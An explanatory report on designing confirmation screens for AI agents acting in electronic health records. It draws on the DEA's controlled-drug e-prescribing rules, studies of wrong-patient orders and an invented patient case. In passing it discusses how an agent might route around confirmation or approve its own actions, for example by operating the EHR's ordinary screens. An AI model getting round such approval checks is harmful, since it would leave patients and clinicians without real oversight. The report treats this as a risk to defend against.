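# What a confirmation screen must show before an AI agent acts in healthcare

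## What a confirmation screen is for, and which actions need one

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software that holds a patient's clinical record and that clinicians use to order drugs, tests and referrals. An AI agent works on a task by taking actions in other software as well as producing text. In healthcare, agents can now prepare orders, change records, and write to patients, clinics and insurers. Before some of these actions take effect, the software pauses and asks a person to approve them. A confirmation is that person's approval of one specified action. The reviewer is the person who gives or refuses it, and may be a clinician, a member of staff, or a patient whose own agent is acting.

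The reviewer rarely watches the agent work and can check little beyond what the confirmation screen shows. The agent may have gone through dozens of documents before the screen appears, but the reviewer sees only a few lines and two buttons. If those lines leave out the fax number, the log may later show an approval even though nobody checked the number.

### From reading a record to sending it

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), a post for the EHR vendors' trade association, describes an agent that plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes, hands the task to a person or stops. In the post's example of a colonoscopy referral, an assistant that only generates text would draft the scheduling message. An agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information, contact the patient,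 offer slots, book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless it flagged something.

Inside an EHR, this covers five kinds of step. The agent reads or changes the record by issuing a tool call, which is an exact machine instruction such as "create this medication order". These calls often use FHIR, the standard format for software to read and write health records.

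| Step | What the agent does | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Retrieves results, notes and the medication list | Any use of what it found |
| Draft | Composes a note or message that nobody has received | Everything in the draft |
| Prepare | Fills in an order and leaves it for signature | The order itself, before it reaches the patient |
| Write | Changes the record or makes an order active | Later effects, if someone notices in time |
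| Send | Passes information to a patient, clinic, insurer or other outside party | Usually nothing |

A confirmation can prevent harm in the short time after the agent has settled exactly what it will do and before it writes or sends anything. If the reviewer approves earlier, the details could still change, and once the agent has acted, the reviewer is correcting something already done.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on AI in academic medical centres, similarly puts the safety boundary between suggesting an action and executing it. Its examples of execution are sending a message in a patient's portal, submitting a prior authorization request (which asks an insurer to approve treatment in advance) and updating a medication list. A person may nominally supervise all of these without approving any one of them. Vaidya (2026) points out in *AMA releases governance framework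 for agentic AI in healthcare* that a wrong decision partway through such a task can then injure a patient before a clinician can step in. Roberts and Kowalczyk observe that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so they would supervise it through the record of those steps. A good log lets a hospital reconstruct what went wrong, but it cannot undo an action such as sending a fax.

An agent should stop for confirmation only before a consequential action, meaning one that changes a clinical record or sends information outside the system, and that can harm someone or be hard to undo. If it stops at every step, people develop approval fatigue, the habit of confirming without reading.

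This definition is based on an action's effect, because the name of a software function is a poor guide to what it does. A "read" by an agent that runs on an outside company's servers also sends the data to that company. The same function may move a routine check-up by a day, which harms nobody, or cancel a biopsy slot that took two months to get.

Reversing an action in the software may not reverse its effect on the patient. A clinician can restore an old dose in the EHR in seconds, but by then the patient may have taken the new tablets for a month. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect the most valuable early uses of clinical agents to be in work such as referral intake, prior authorization and follow-up outreach, partly because many actions there are reversible and explicit policy can constrain them. But their discussion of prior authorization shows that even a reversible action can cause a delay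 that can't be undone. Suppose an agent submits an unreviewed request and the insurer's denial arrives a week later. They ask who is responsible for handling the denial, and whether the care team hears of it while there is still time to act. Even if staff resubmit the form, the patient has already lost a week.

### What agents do in late 2026

EHR vendors' own clinical agents mostly draft notes and prepare orders. On February 2, 2026, Oracle Health extended its Clinical AI Agent to create orders for lab tests, imaging, prescriptions, referrals and follow-up appointments during a visit. Two days later Epic, the largest EHR vendor in the United States, released AI Charting, which listens to the visit, drafts the note and suggests orders, as Becker's Hospital Review reported.

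Agents that act with less supervision work mainly in administration. Hospital executives described their use of agents to Becker's Hospital Review before the autumn's announcements. At Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system, AI agents in the call centre cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not extended them beyond those departments. An executive at Northwestern Medicine said that for high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents.

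On October 21, 2026, Epic launched Connectors, which let its agents find information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). Connectors work with Epic's own AI tools, Emmie, Art and Penny, and with the custom agents that hospitals build with its Agent Factory.

Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*, reports that Epic next intends to let outside agents connect to its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI applications to data sources and tools. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's relations with outside developers, gave no release month for the incoming connections and did not specify which clinical or administrative functions they would expose. Which functions they expose matters most for confirmation, since a connection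 that only reads results raises far fewer questions than one that places orders.

Brendan Keeler, an interoperability consultant on the same panel, argued that MCP inherits whatever limits the EHR puts on its functions, while software that operates the EHR's ordinary screens can sometimes reach more of a workflow. A hospital that builds its confirmation step only into the official connection may therefore miss an agent that clicks through the EHR as a clinician would.

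Roberts and Kowalczyk cite a 2026 evaluation in which agents completed long healthcare workflows, such as prior authorization, only a fraction of the time, and did even worse when they had to repeat them. Models have improved quickly, so that result may already be out of date. Better models would weaken the case for confirming every routine step, but they would help less with errors that were already in the record.

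The American Medical Association (AMA) addressed the question of how much an agent may do on October 13, 2026, in a governance framework for agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, which Aarathi Kallur and a co-author quote in a legal summary, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Authority and oversight can then change as the evidence, the performance, the risk or the technology changes. The AMA turns this into four questions:

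- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What evidence shows that it can perform the function, and what happens if it fails?
- What may it do, under what conditions and with what oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Confirmation belongs under the third question. Under the AMA's principle, a hospital might let a new agent prepare dose changes for signature, study how often clinicians correct them, and only then consider letting it write some without a signature. If the agent's performance slipped, the hospital would require signatures again. Each provider is responsible for defining the permitted actions and the oversight, and the framework is not binding. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) adds that the AMA will use the questions to guide its own work on liability, licensure and regulation,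 so they may gain force later.

State legislatures have passed binding rules, though on narrower points. KFF counts eight states that in 2026 restricted insurers from denying or reducing coverage based solely on an automated system's output. California passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools, and clinicians can hardly exercise that judgement if a confirmation screen omits the facts.

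### The case of Maria Alvarez

Maria Alvarez, an invented patient with type 2 diabetes, takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Her latest blood test shows that her eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, has fallen from 52 to 38. The kidneys clear metformin from the body, so when they fail, the drug can build up and contribute to lactic acidosis, a rare and dangerous excess of acid in the blood.

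After detecting the fall, an agent working for her primary care clinic proposes halving her metformin dose to 500 mg twice a day and faxing a referral with supporting records to an outside kidney clinic.

If 38 is Maria's true eGFR, the proposed dose is defensible, and many clinicians would order it themselves. The US labelling, which the Food and Drug Administration revised in 2016, rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. If a patient already on the drug falls below 45, the prescriber has to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. The US labelling doesn't call for halving the dose at that point, but the international kidney guideline group KDIGO recommended in 2022 that it be halved at an eGFR of 30 to 44, and European labelling caps the daily total at 1,000 mg in the same range.

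Four things are wrong all the same.

- The clinic has another patient called Maria Alvares. A reviewer who sees only a name could approve the change for the wrong woman.
- The blood sample dates from a week when Maria had a stomach illness and was dehydrated. Dehydration can push the eGFR down for a while, and it may recover once she drinks and eats normally. A clinician who knew this might pause the metformin until she was well and repeat the test, whereas a lasting cut could let her blood sugar climb for no reason.
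- The kidney clinic has moved, and the fax number in the directory no longer belongs to it.
- The packet includes a note from an addiction-treatment programme Maria attended years ago, which the kidney clinic did not ask for.

All four faults can occur even when the agent reasons well. It may have read the number, applied the guideline and copied the fax number from the directory correctly. The faults lie in the supporting facts (the record entries and other sources that a proposed action is based on, with their dates) and in the payload (everything an outgoing message carries, including attachments and identifiers). A screen reading "Reduce metformin and refer to nephrology for Maria Alvarez?" would hide all four.

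The two actions also differ in how reversible they are. A clinician can cancel the new prescription if the pharmacy has not yet filled it. A fax can't be recalled once it is sent, and a stranger may then have Maria's records.

### Confirmation, consent and access rights

Three different permissions are in play when the agent makes this proposal, and people often treat one as if it supplied the others.

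Access rights are technical settings that determine which records an agent can open and which functions it can use. The link between ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, which OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, has restrictive ones. Clinicians can use it to ask which screenings a patient is due for, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. But the link is read-only, each user signs in through their own Epic account, and it opens only records that the user could already see, according to Diario TI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare se integra con Epic para analizar historiales médicos* (2026). An agent with those rights could not change Maria's prescription even if someone confirmed the change. An agent with the right to write medication orders could change hers and probably those of every other patient at the clinic, but that right does not establish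 whether 500 mg is the correct dose. In *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) write that agents increase the need for bounded permissions, audit trails, recovery from errors and escalation to a person.

Patient consent is the patient's agreement to a use or disclosure of their information. US privacy law generally lets a clinic send ordinary records to another clinic for treatment without a signed form, but it generally requires the patient's written consent for records from an addiction-treatment programme. Maria's physician does not supply that consent by confirming the referral, and even if Maria has consented, the fax number could still be wrong.

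The federal agency that runs Medicare published a roadmap on November 13, 2026 under which patients should know about, and consent to, the use of AI in their care. National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) notes that the document is not binding. A patient could give this broad consent without agreeing to a particular dose.

Sometimes a single choice grants two of these permissions. TechTarget's *Athenahealth, Claude team up to let patients query their EHR data* reports that the EHR vendor athenahealth lets patients link their records to Anthropic's Claude. Patients sign in with their own credentials, choose which information to make available and can withdraw access at any time. That choice expresses consent and sets the access rights, but it doesn't confirm any later action. A blanket permission is a single yes in advance to all later actions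 or disclosures for a patient. It can't serve as confirmation because nobody can check a dose or a fax number that does not exist yet. A standing rule is a narrower advance permission that limits the action, recipient, data, purpose and time.

Who should confirm an action depends on whom the agent works for. When it works for the clinic, the reviewer needs authority over the action. A clinician authorized to prescribe metformin confirms the dose. The same clinician could confirm the referral, or a staff member who handles records could do it and is more likely to know that the kidney clinic has moved. The AMA's approach to accountability is relevant to this choice because it ties responsibility to a person's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A physician who confirmed the referral on a screen that didn't show the fax number had little ability to prevent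 the misdirected fax.

If the agent works for Maria, she reviews whatever it sends on her behalf. She is well placed to catch some of the errors because she remembers being ill that week and would recognise the old treatment note. But she cannot authorise the prescription. If her agent asks for a lower dose, the clinic receives a request, and a clinician there has to make a separate decision about the order. According to TechTarget, the athenahealth link retrieves data to answer the patient's questions, so it does not yet involve this handover. Epic's incoming connections could involve it in 2027, depending on which functions Epic opens to patients' agents.

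## A confirmation screen written into law: prescriptions for controlled drugs

US law already lists the fields a clinician must see before approving an electronic prescription for a controlled drug. Controlled drugs, such as opioids, stimulants and sedatives, carry a risk of abuse and dependence and account for 10 to 11 percent of US prescriptions. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates them and did not allow electronic prescriptions for them until 2010.

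DEA proposed a rule in June 2008 and received 194 comments from prescribers, pharmacies, states, software makers and others. Its *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010) contains the revised rule and the agency's answers. The rule is formally interim. According to a 2020 update to Bricker's *DEA’s Interim Final Rule Allows Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), DEA reopened it for comment in 2020 and expected to issue a final version. In mid-2026, however, the provisions on the screen still read as they did in 2010.

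DEA wrote the rule mainly to prevent diversion, the leakage of prescribed drugs into illegal use. It wanted only registered prescribers to be able to sign, and proof of who had signed, so that nobody could later deny having signed a prescription. It called improved quality of care an admirable goal that lay outside its statutory authority. DEA designed the screen more against forgery than against poor medical decisions, which matters to anyone borrowing it for AI agents.

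### The signing sequence

A prescriber or a staff member first enters the prescription. The regulations call the staff member the prescriber's "agent", by which DEA meant people such as nurses. The software must then display the fields listed in eCFR's *Electronic prescription application requirements*, the current text of section 1311.120. The rule doesn't apply to Maria Alvarez's metformin, which is not a controlled drug, but her new prescription can illustrate what the screen would contain.

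| Required field | Maria's prescription |
|---|---|
| Date of issue | The day her physician signs |
| Patient's full name | Maria Alvarez |
| Drug name | Metformin |
| Strength and form, quantity, directions | 500 mg tablets; 60 tablets; one tablet twice a day |
| Number of refills, where the law allows them | 3 |
| Earliest date the pharmacy may fill it | Blank; needed only for a series of prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs |
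| Prescriber's name, address and DEA registration number | Her physician's details |
| Statement of what signing does | The same wording for every patient |

Section 1311.140, which appears as eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription*, gives the order of events. Together the two sections work like this:

1. The prescriber opens a list of prescriptions for a single patient, with the required fields on display.
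2. The prescriber marks each prescription that is ready to sign. If anyone then changes a required detail, the prescriber must review the prescription and mark it again.
3. The screen shows a statement that, by completing the next step, "you are legally signing the prescription(s)" and authorizing their transmission to the pharmacy. It adds that only the named prescriber may do this.
4. While the details and the statement remain on screen, the software prompts the prescriber for two-factor authentication. This means two of three proofs of identity: something the prescriber knows, such as a password; a physical trait, such as a fingerprint; or a separate device in the prescriber's possession.
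5. Completing the authentication counts as the legal signature. The software stamps the time, archives the prescription and applies a digital signature, a cryptographic seal that exposes any later alteration. Changing a required detail after this point cancels the prescription.

The software must not transmit a prescription if these steps were skipped. The wider set of rules, eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), makes a prescription invalid if any required function was disabled when the prescriber marked and signed it.

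### What prescribers and software makers objected to

Some software makers opposed any required review because nobody has to review a paper prescription before signing it. DEA answered that prescribers have the same responsibility on paper and on screen, and that signing without reading carefully would be irresponsible, particularly when someone else had entered the details. It also pointed to a newer kind of mistake. RAND researchers had reported that prescribers build many electronic prescriptions from drop-down menus, and that some software never shows the selections again, so a click on the wrong patient or drug is hard to catch. A pharmacy organization described prescriptions arriving with cut-off drug names or the wrong strength. In a few anecdotal cases, software had mixed up prescriptions and displayed one patient's drug for another.

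Two software makers argued that too much data would confuse prescribers. They singled out the patient's address, because clinicians usually identify patients by name and date of birth and would seldom recognise a wrong address. DEA took the address off the screen without putting the date of birth in its place, though the transmitted prescription must still include the address. Another request came from a company that wanted the prescriber's details removed so that any of several doctors in a practice could sign. DEA kept those details on the screen, replying that only the practitioner who issued a prescription may sign it.

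Prescribers' organizations also wanted a single "all" box instead of a mark for each prescription. One software maker thought the marks were unnecessary when the screen already made clear which prescriptions were waiting. DEA kept the marks, noting that many patients receive only one controlled drug at a time.

DEA's 2008 proposal would have let a prescriber approve prescriptions for many patients and sign them all together. Two state agencies, an information technology organization and some software makers objected. Commenters feared for patients' safety, and some warned that a prescriber might overlook a fraudulent prescription in a long list. DEA agreed and limited each signature to one patient.

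The proposal would also have made prescribers press a key to declare that they had reviewed all the information and confirmed its accuracy. Commenters predicted that people would click through the declaration without reading it, and many prescribers found it demeaning. DEA shortened the text and dropped the extra keystroke. The final statement explains what authentication does and who may complete it, without making prescribers declare that they have reviewed the information. It refers to "the above information", which makes sense only while the details are still on screen.

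DEA insisted on two-factor authentication because clinic staff share computers and can watch a colleague type a password. In the original design, prescribers authenticated before the review, and the software locked them out after two minutes of inactivity. An insurance organization counted five steps and three confirmations in that design. DEA then adopted a suggestion from software makers to treat authentication itself as the signature. Prescribers now take two actions, marking the prescription and authenticating, and DEA has removed the lockout.

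The rules on changes address the same worry about insiders. The repeated review guards against someone with access to the prescriber's computer altering a quantity between the first review and the signature, and the digital signature guards against changes made after signing.

That signature has to cover only the details that DEA requires on a prescription, which do not include the choice of pharmacy. A software makers' organization said that prescribers rely on staff to add the pharmacy, and asked DEA to let a nurse do so after the prescriber had signed. DEA agreed because staff could add the pharmacy's electronic address without changing the signed details. The screen on which the prescriber authorizes transmission to "the pharmacy" therefore need not name it.

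The software must also keep an audit trail, a protected record of who created, changed, marked, signed, sent or deleted each prescription, when, and whether the action succeeded. It must check this trail every day for signs of a security problem. One software maker said daily checks were not feasible. DEA replied that software companies had described their audit trails at a 2006 hearing, and cited a 2009 survey in which 83 percent of respondents had logs of access to patient records.

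Prescribers also receive a monthly list of the controlled-drug prescriptions issued in their name. DEA first wanted to require prescribers to read it, so that they would spot patients they had never seen or drugs they had never prescribed. Commenters objected that this would be difficult without checking patients' charts, and some said prescribers would worry about liability for any fraud they missed. The agency dropped that requirement but still required the list to be sent automatically, reasoning that more prescribers would look at it than if they had to request it.

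Several prescribers' organizations and a software maker asked for tests of the requirements before DEA imposed them. DEA declined, arguing that software products differed so much that a pilot would not necessarily show whether an approach was workable for any particular product. The agency therefore had reports of errors and many arguments from the screen's future users, but no trial showing that prescribers would catch more mistakes with it.

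### Maria's prescription as a test of the model

On this screen, Maria's physician would see a familiar drug, a plausible dose and clear directions, and could still miss all four faults in the agent's proposal. Only Maria's name would distinguish her from Maria Alvares. The screen would omit the blood test and the stomach illness. Because the rule covers only prescriptions, the screen would also omit the referral, along with its outdated fax number and the addiction-treatment note.

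The missing blood test is the most serious gap, and it results from how DEA assumes prescriptions are written. DEA's policy statement *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (October 2010) reserves the medical decision for the practitioner but allows staff to enter or communicate it. The prescriber then checks the screen against a decision already made, and the drug, dose and quantity are usually enough for that.

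A physician may first learn of the AI agent's proposed dose cut from the confirmation screen. In that case, the physician has no earlier decision to compare the proposal with and has to check it against the supporting facts instead.

A renewal request, like an action proposed by an AI agent, can start with someone other than the prescriber. Commenters on DEA's 2008 proposal said that when a renewal request for an ordinary drug arrived, prescribers had to minimise or temporarily cancel it, check the chart to see whether a renewal was appropriate, and then answer. Some commenters suggested a simple dialog box with three buttons: Agree, Cancel and Check Record. DEA adopted other ideas from the same group of comments but did not require the Check Record button.

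DEA set only minimum requirements, so software makers can still add a button that opens the patient's chart. But the physician would then have to find the right result among hundreds. If an agent relied on a particular blood test, its software can show that test on the confirmation screen with a link to the original.

The software makers' warning about clutter still applies to an agent's screen. Their case against showing the address suggests judging any extra field by whether the reviewer would recognise an error in it. They say clinicians do use the date of birth, so it is a good candidate for a second patient identifier. A reviewer would also notice a wrong date for Maria's blood sample if the screen showed it beside the record of her illness, but would not notice a wrong internal database number for the same test.

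Leaving the pharmacy off a prescription screen is easier to defend than leaving the recipient off a referral screen. A pharmacist has a separate legal duty to check that a controlled-drug prescription is valid, but nobody checks a misdirected fax before a stranger can read it. An agent's screen therefore has to show the recipient before the reviewer confirms, and staff should not be able to fill it in afterwards. The screen also has to list what is being sent. The DEA had less need for such a list because a prescription is a short form with known fields, whereas a referral packet can contain almost anything in the chart.

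Most of the signing sequence would work for agents with few changes. Maria's dose change and her referral would each need a separate mark, so the physician could approve one and refuse the other. Both could appear on one screen because they concern the same patient, but another patient's refill could not appear there. The details would stay visible until the physician approves, and any change to them would require another review. Just as unsigned prescriptions cannot leave the system, the software should block any consequential action that lacks its required confirmation, even if an agent attempts it by another route.

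Two-factor authentication can also prevent an agent from approving its own prescriptions. An agent that operates the EHR's ordinary screens might be able to tick a ready mark, but it could not supply the physician's fingerprint or a code from a device the physician carries. Authentication proves who approved an action, but not that they read it. Requiring it for every appointment reminder would be excessive, but a hospital might reasonably reserve it for opioid orders and other actions where a false approval could do serious harm.

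The audit trail needs more changes. DEA's version records the identity of "the person taking the action", so an agent working through a physician's account could appear as the physician. An agent's log should record which agent prepared the proposal and who confirmed it. It should also keep a copy of what the screen displayed, including the supporting facts. Without that copy, a hospital investigating a harmful dose change could not tell whether the physician had overlooked the date of Maria's blood test or had never been shown it.

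## Showing which patient the action affects

A sound order can harm someone if it goes into the wrong chart. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) describe three mix-ups in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. A clinician ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's chart, labelled "MC Jane Doe" (MC for male child), for his mother's. Surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as a patient awaiting that operation. A patient in cardiac arrest died without treatment because the team had opened another person's record and followed its do-not-resuscitate order.

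### How orders reach the wrong chart

Interruptions accounted for 80.6 percent of wrong-patient orders and clicking a neighbouring name for only 10.6 percent, according to Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. Researchers telephoned clinicians shortly after the errors to learn the causes. Some clinicians had switched to a second patient's record to deal with the interruption and then placed the first patient's order there. In the early years of electronic ordering, surveys and focus groups had attributed these errors to clinicians clicking the name next to the one they meant.

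*Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 studies, all from the United States, lists similar surnames, similar ages and nearby beds among the risk factors for wrong-patient orders. A mix-up can also begin at registration. Weatherford and colleagues note that the software that matches an arriving patient to existing records sometimes selects another person's record. Every later screen would then show the wrong identity.

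Staff report few of these errors. Voluntary reports suggested that an average hospital had nine a year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a summary of its patient safety research. Researchers now search EHR logs instead, using the retract-and-reorder measure. It counts each time a clinician cancels an order within 10 minutes of placing it, then places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. If a doctor orders a chest X-ray for one patient at 9:00, cancels it at 9:04 and orders one for another patient at 9:06, the first order was probably a mistake.

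In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) checked 223 such events and confirmed 170 as wrong-patient orders. The measure's positive predictive value, the share of flagged events that are real errors, was therefore 76.2 percent. In another study that Garrod and colleagues cite, it was 66.7 percent. Some false alarms are coincidences, as when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then orders the same thing for the next patient.

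Adelman and colleagues applied the measure to four hospitals' records for 2009 and estimated that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient. According to Columbia University, that was 58 in every 100,000 orders, and about one clinician in six had placed at least one. The rate is higher in emergency departments, at 142 to 202 per 100,000 in the studies that Garrod and colleagues reviewed.

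The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians catch themselves, so it misses every order that reaches the patient unnoticed. It also misses orders that a nurse or pharmacist cancels, and orders that the clinician cancels but never places for the right patient. Spector and colleagues defend using near misses on the grounds that they have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often, which gives a trial enough events to compare. Even so, a falling count does not always mean safer care. A display that helped clinicians notice a mistake just after signing would raise the count while protecting patients.

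### Making the clinician stop and check

Adelman and colleagues used the measure in a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. A session is a series of orders that one clinician places for one patient. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to proceed. A second group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen. The third group ordered as usual.

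The alert cut the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (odds ratio 0.84, 95 percent confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Typing the initials cut them by 40 percent (0.60, 0.50 to 0.71). The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A clinician can dismiss an alert without reading it but has to find the initials to type them.

Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, had a similar result when they required initials and year of birth. Wrong-patient near misses fell by 35 percent over an eight-week project. Doctors said informally that they often realised they had the wrong patient before typing anything. During testing, the prompt sometimes failed to appear, and a clinician who had misidentified a patient could not place orders for that patient for the rest of the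 visit. The team fixed both faults.

Forcing people to wait also helps. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in five emergency departments where every ordering session opened with a dialog that clinicians could not dismiss for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. The study was not randomised, but the drop remained when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group, and two years later the rate was still 24.8 percent below its starting point.

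All these checks take time. Typing identifiers added 6.6 seconds to a session in Adelman's trial. In Lombardi's emergency department, it added 6.2 seconds at first and 4.0 once clinicians were used to it. Green's dialog took clinicians 4.2 seconds on average, or about two minutes a shift. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one event took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, because most sessions already had the right patient. At 4.2 seconds each, that is roughly 1,300 dialogs per event.

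### Photographs

A photograph at the top of the chart requires no action from the clinician. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.56 million orders in a Boston emergency department whose registration staff had begun photographing patients. Clinicians placed 23 percent of the orders with a photograph on display. There were 186 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders without a photograph and 133 per 100,000 with one.

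After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio for wrong-patient errors was 0.57 for patients with photographs compared with those without. The effect was larger than in the raw figures because clinicians made fewer of these errors with the sickest patients, who were also less likely to have photographs, and this lowered the raw error rate in the group without them. Across all of the hospital's orders, the effect was smaller, with an odds ratio of 0.77. The department spent less than $1,600 on handheld devices and accessories.

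*Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar difference at children's hospitals in the south-eastern United States. Of 3.4 million inpatient ordering sessions, 944 contained a retract-and-reorder event. The adjusted odds ratio for an event with a patient photograph, compared with no photograph, was 0.60 (0.48 to 0.75).

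Neither study assigned photographs at random, so neither can show that the photographs prevented the errors. Patients with photographs may have come on quieter days, or their clinicians may have known them better. Statistical adjustment can account for what the hospital recorded, such as the department and the severity of illness, but the records did not include which clinicians were interrupted, how well they knew the patient, or whether they looked at the photographs. The overall error rate in the children's hospitals fell from 31.9 to 24.3 per 100,000 sessions after the full roll-out. This drop is harder to attribute to differences between children with and without photographs, but the pandemic was changing much else in hospitals during the study, which ran from January 2020 to July 2022.

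Adelman has since led a randomised trial of patient photographs, which ran in New York and Baltimore from late 2021. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2018) republishes, clinicians using Epic's EHR saw a photograph in the banner at the top of the chart, in a pop-up alert, in both places or in neither. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reports in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* that all three photograph groups placed significantly fewer wrong-patient orders than the group without photographs. The banner did about as well as the pop-up, and Adelman judged that adding the pop-up was probably not worth the extra alert fatigue.

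AHRQ gives no effect sizes, so its account supports the direction of the earlier findings but does not show that the benefit is as large as 40 percent. The trial also did not compare a photograph with typing the patient's identifiers. On current evidence, a photograph is the better default because it takes none of the clinician's time, although typing has stronger published results from a randomised trial.

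### When an agent picks the patient

In all of these studies, a clinician chose the patient and then placed the order. The clinician usually had a particular patient in mind, and the error was that the chart on screen belonged to someone else. A familiar face or a date of birth can expose that error.

A reviewer confirming an agent's proposal may not have a particular patient in mind, because the agent found the patient, perhaps by scanning the night's blood results. The reviewer may also be covering for a colleague and never have opened the chart. Such a reviewer would not recognize the patient's photograph or notice a wrong date of birth. The screen therefore has to show the context a treating clinician would remember, such as when the clinic last saw the patient, who is responsible for her care and what prompted the proposal.

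Having the reviewer type the patient's identifiers would probably lose some of its value too, because a reviewer who doesn't know the patient would copy the initials from the confirmation screen even if the agent had chosen the wrong person.

Software is better suited than a reviewer to checking that a proposed order and the results behind it belong to the same patient. In FHIR, a medication order and a blood result each contain a reference to a patient's record. Before showing the reviewer anything, the software can compare the reference in the order with those in all the results, and block the proposal if any differ. It should also take the name and photograph on the screen from the record that the tool call will change. If the agent supplied them instead, the screen could show one patient while the order went to another. Neither measure can catch a blood result that the laboratory filed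 under the wrong patient, because all the references would match.

The studies don't show how often agents pick the wrong patient, because none of them tested an agent, and Spector and colleagues exclude computer-generated orders from the retract-and-reorder count. The count would also work poorly for agents. If a reviewer refuses a proposal for the wrong patient, there is no order to cancel, and if the agent places the corrected order under its own account, the same clinician has not reordered it. A hospital using agents would need to record each refusal and its reason, to measure how often reviewers caught the mistake, and each wrong-patient action found later, to identify some of the mistakes they missed.

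### What the screen needs, and what Maria's would show

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has long required staff to match a patient on at least two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, before giving treatment. A room number does not count, since patients move. Weatherford and colleagues acknowledge that staff sometimes skip the check at the bedside.

The latest revision of the SAFER guide on patient identification, a set of US government recommendations for EHRs, recommends identifying information on every part of the EHR's display and photographs in several places. It grades both recommendations as strong, meaning that studies support them. It grades warnings about similar names as medium, a grade that can rest on expert opinion or reports of harm. The 2016 edition listed this identifying information as full name, date of birth, gender, record number, location,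 recent photograph and responsible physician.

A confirmation screen for an agent can start from that list. The table applies it to Maria Alvarez, with invented details.

| Item | What Maria's screen shows | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Full name | Maria ALVAREZ | It is how most people refer to her |
| Date of birth | 14 March 1961 | It separates her from people with similar names |
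| Record number | 4471902 | It settles which record the action will change |
| Photograph | Taken at registration in 2024 | Someone who knows her can spot a mismatch |
| Current visit | None today; last seen on 6 October by her own physician | It places her for a reviewer who has not opened the chart |
| Similar-name warning | Also at this clinic: Maria ALVARES, born 2 September 1958 | It gives the reviewer a reason to compare |
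| Patients covered | Maria Alvarez only | One identity applies to everything on the screen |

The date of birth is the most useful detail for telling two patients apart. The alert in Adelman's 2013 trial showed age, which is much less precise. If a clinic's patients are spread evenly across an 80-year age range, any two of them have about a 1 in 80 chance of being the same age and about a 1 in 29,000 chance of sharing a full date of birth. Twins share a date of birth and often a surname, so the record number is the reliable way to tell them apart, though hardly anyone would recognise a wrong one at a glance.

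The screen also has to work without a photograph. In the children's hospitals, Black and Hispanic patients were less likely to have one, and staff did not photograph babies under six months. A clinic that relied on photographs alone would protect some groups of patients less than others. When there is no photograph, the screen should show that none exists, and the other details should be enough to identify the patient.

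When patients have similar names, the screen should help reviewers tell them apart, not just show a general caution. In a before-and-after study, a 50-bed neonatal unit replaced labels such as "Babygirl Jackson" with ones built on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient near miss fell by 36 percent. Adults can't be renamed this way, but the screen can show the two names together and make the differing letter easy to see. It should do this only when another patient has a similar name, or reviewers will stop reading the warning.

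The evidence for showing only one patient per screen is weaker than it looks. Experts long advised that an EHR should let clinicians open only one record at a time. Spector and colleagues describe a trial of that advice, led by Adelman, that randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to a limit of one or four open records. Across 12.1 million orders, the one-record group had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000 and the four-record group had 88.0, a difference that chance could easily explain. Clinicians allowed four records had only one open in two thirds of their sessions, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The revised SAFER guide dropped the advice, partly because clinicians found risky ways around the limit, such as borrowing a colleague's login.

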